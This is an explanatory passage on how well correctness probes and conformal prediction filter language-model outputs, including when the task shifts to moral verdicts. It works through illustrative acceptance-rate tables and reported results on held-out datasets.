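Here *g* is the share of all outputs that are good, *a* is the share of good outputs that the software accepts, and *b* is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The numbers below are illustrative. Each row covers 1,000 outputs, and the developer is assumed to have settled on a standard for "good".

| Situation | Good outputs | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
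|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accepts 80% of good and 10% of bad | 800 | 640 | 20 | 97% |
| Harder task: same acceptance rates | 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| Harder task: accepts 60% of good and 40% of bad | 400 | 240 | 240 | 50% |

In the second row, the signal separates good outputs from bad ones as well as it does in the first. The share of accepted outputs that are good falls to 84% only because the model produces more bad outputs. In the last row, the signal is also worse at separating them. Half of the accepted outputs are good, which is only slightly better than the 40% from accepting everything.

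Without labels, the developer would see only that the software accepts 660, 380 and 480 outputs in the three cases. It accepts more in the third case than in the second, even though its decisions are much worse. The developer might notice that something has changed since trivia but couldn't tell from these counts how many bad outputs the software accepts.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In its usual form, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a correctness probe, it can instead limit the share of wrong answers that the software accepts.

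Suppose a developer wants to accept at most 30% of wrong answers and has 99 wrong answers from a labelled calibration set. The developer accepts only new answers that score above the 70th-lowest probe score in that group. If a new wrong answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, it has a 30% chance of being in the top 30 and so being accepted. The probe doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, although a poor probe will also reject many right answers.

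The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. There is no reason to expect wrong trivia answers and bad moral verdicts to meet this condition, since the probe may score one group much higher. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that exchangeability can fail even when the model and task stay the same, because changing how the model generates its answers can change the scores.

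Some versions allow for a limited kind of change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) considers new data that mix familiar tasks in unknown proportions, and tests this with trivia and grade-school mathematics. Both tasks appear in the calibration data, so the experiment doesn't cover an entirely new task.

Azizian and colleagues tested the harder case by again holding out one dataset at a time and choosing the threshold without using it. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. They compared the probe's default threshold with standard conformal prediction and with a more conservative version designed for multiple tasks.

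| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but in at least a fifth of the test runs (the 80th percentile and above), the software accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The multi-task version usually stayed under the limit, but it rejected about three-quarters of the right answers.

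Azizian and colleagues attribute this drawback to the probe's poor ranking of answers on the new task. Conformal prediction can raise the threshold until few wrong answers pass, but it can't change the order of the scores, so many right answers fall below the threshold too.

A developer who wanted such a guarantee for moral verdicts would need a calibration set of verdicts that people had labelled under one of the standards above. If a panel supplied the labels, the guarantee would limit how often the software accepts verdicts the panel would reject, but only for dilemmas exchangeable with those in the calibration set.
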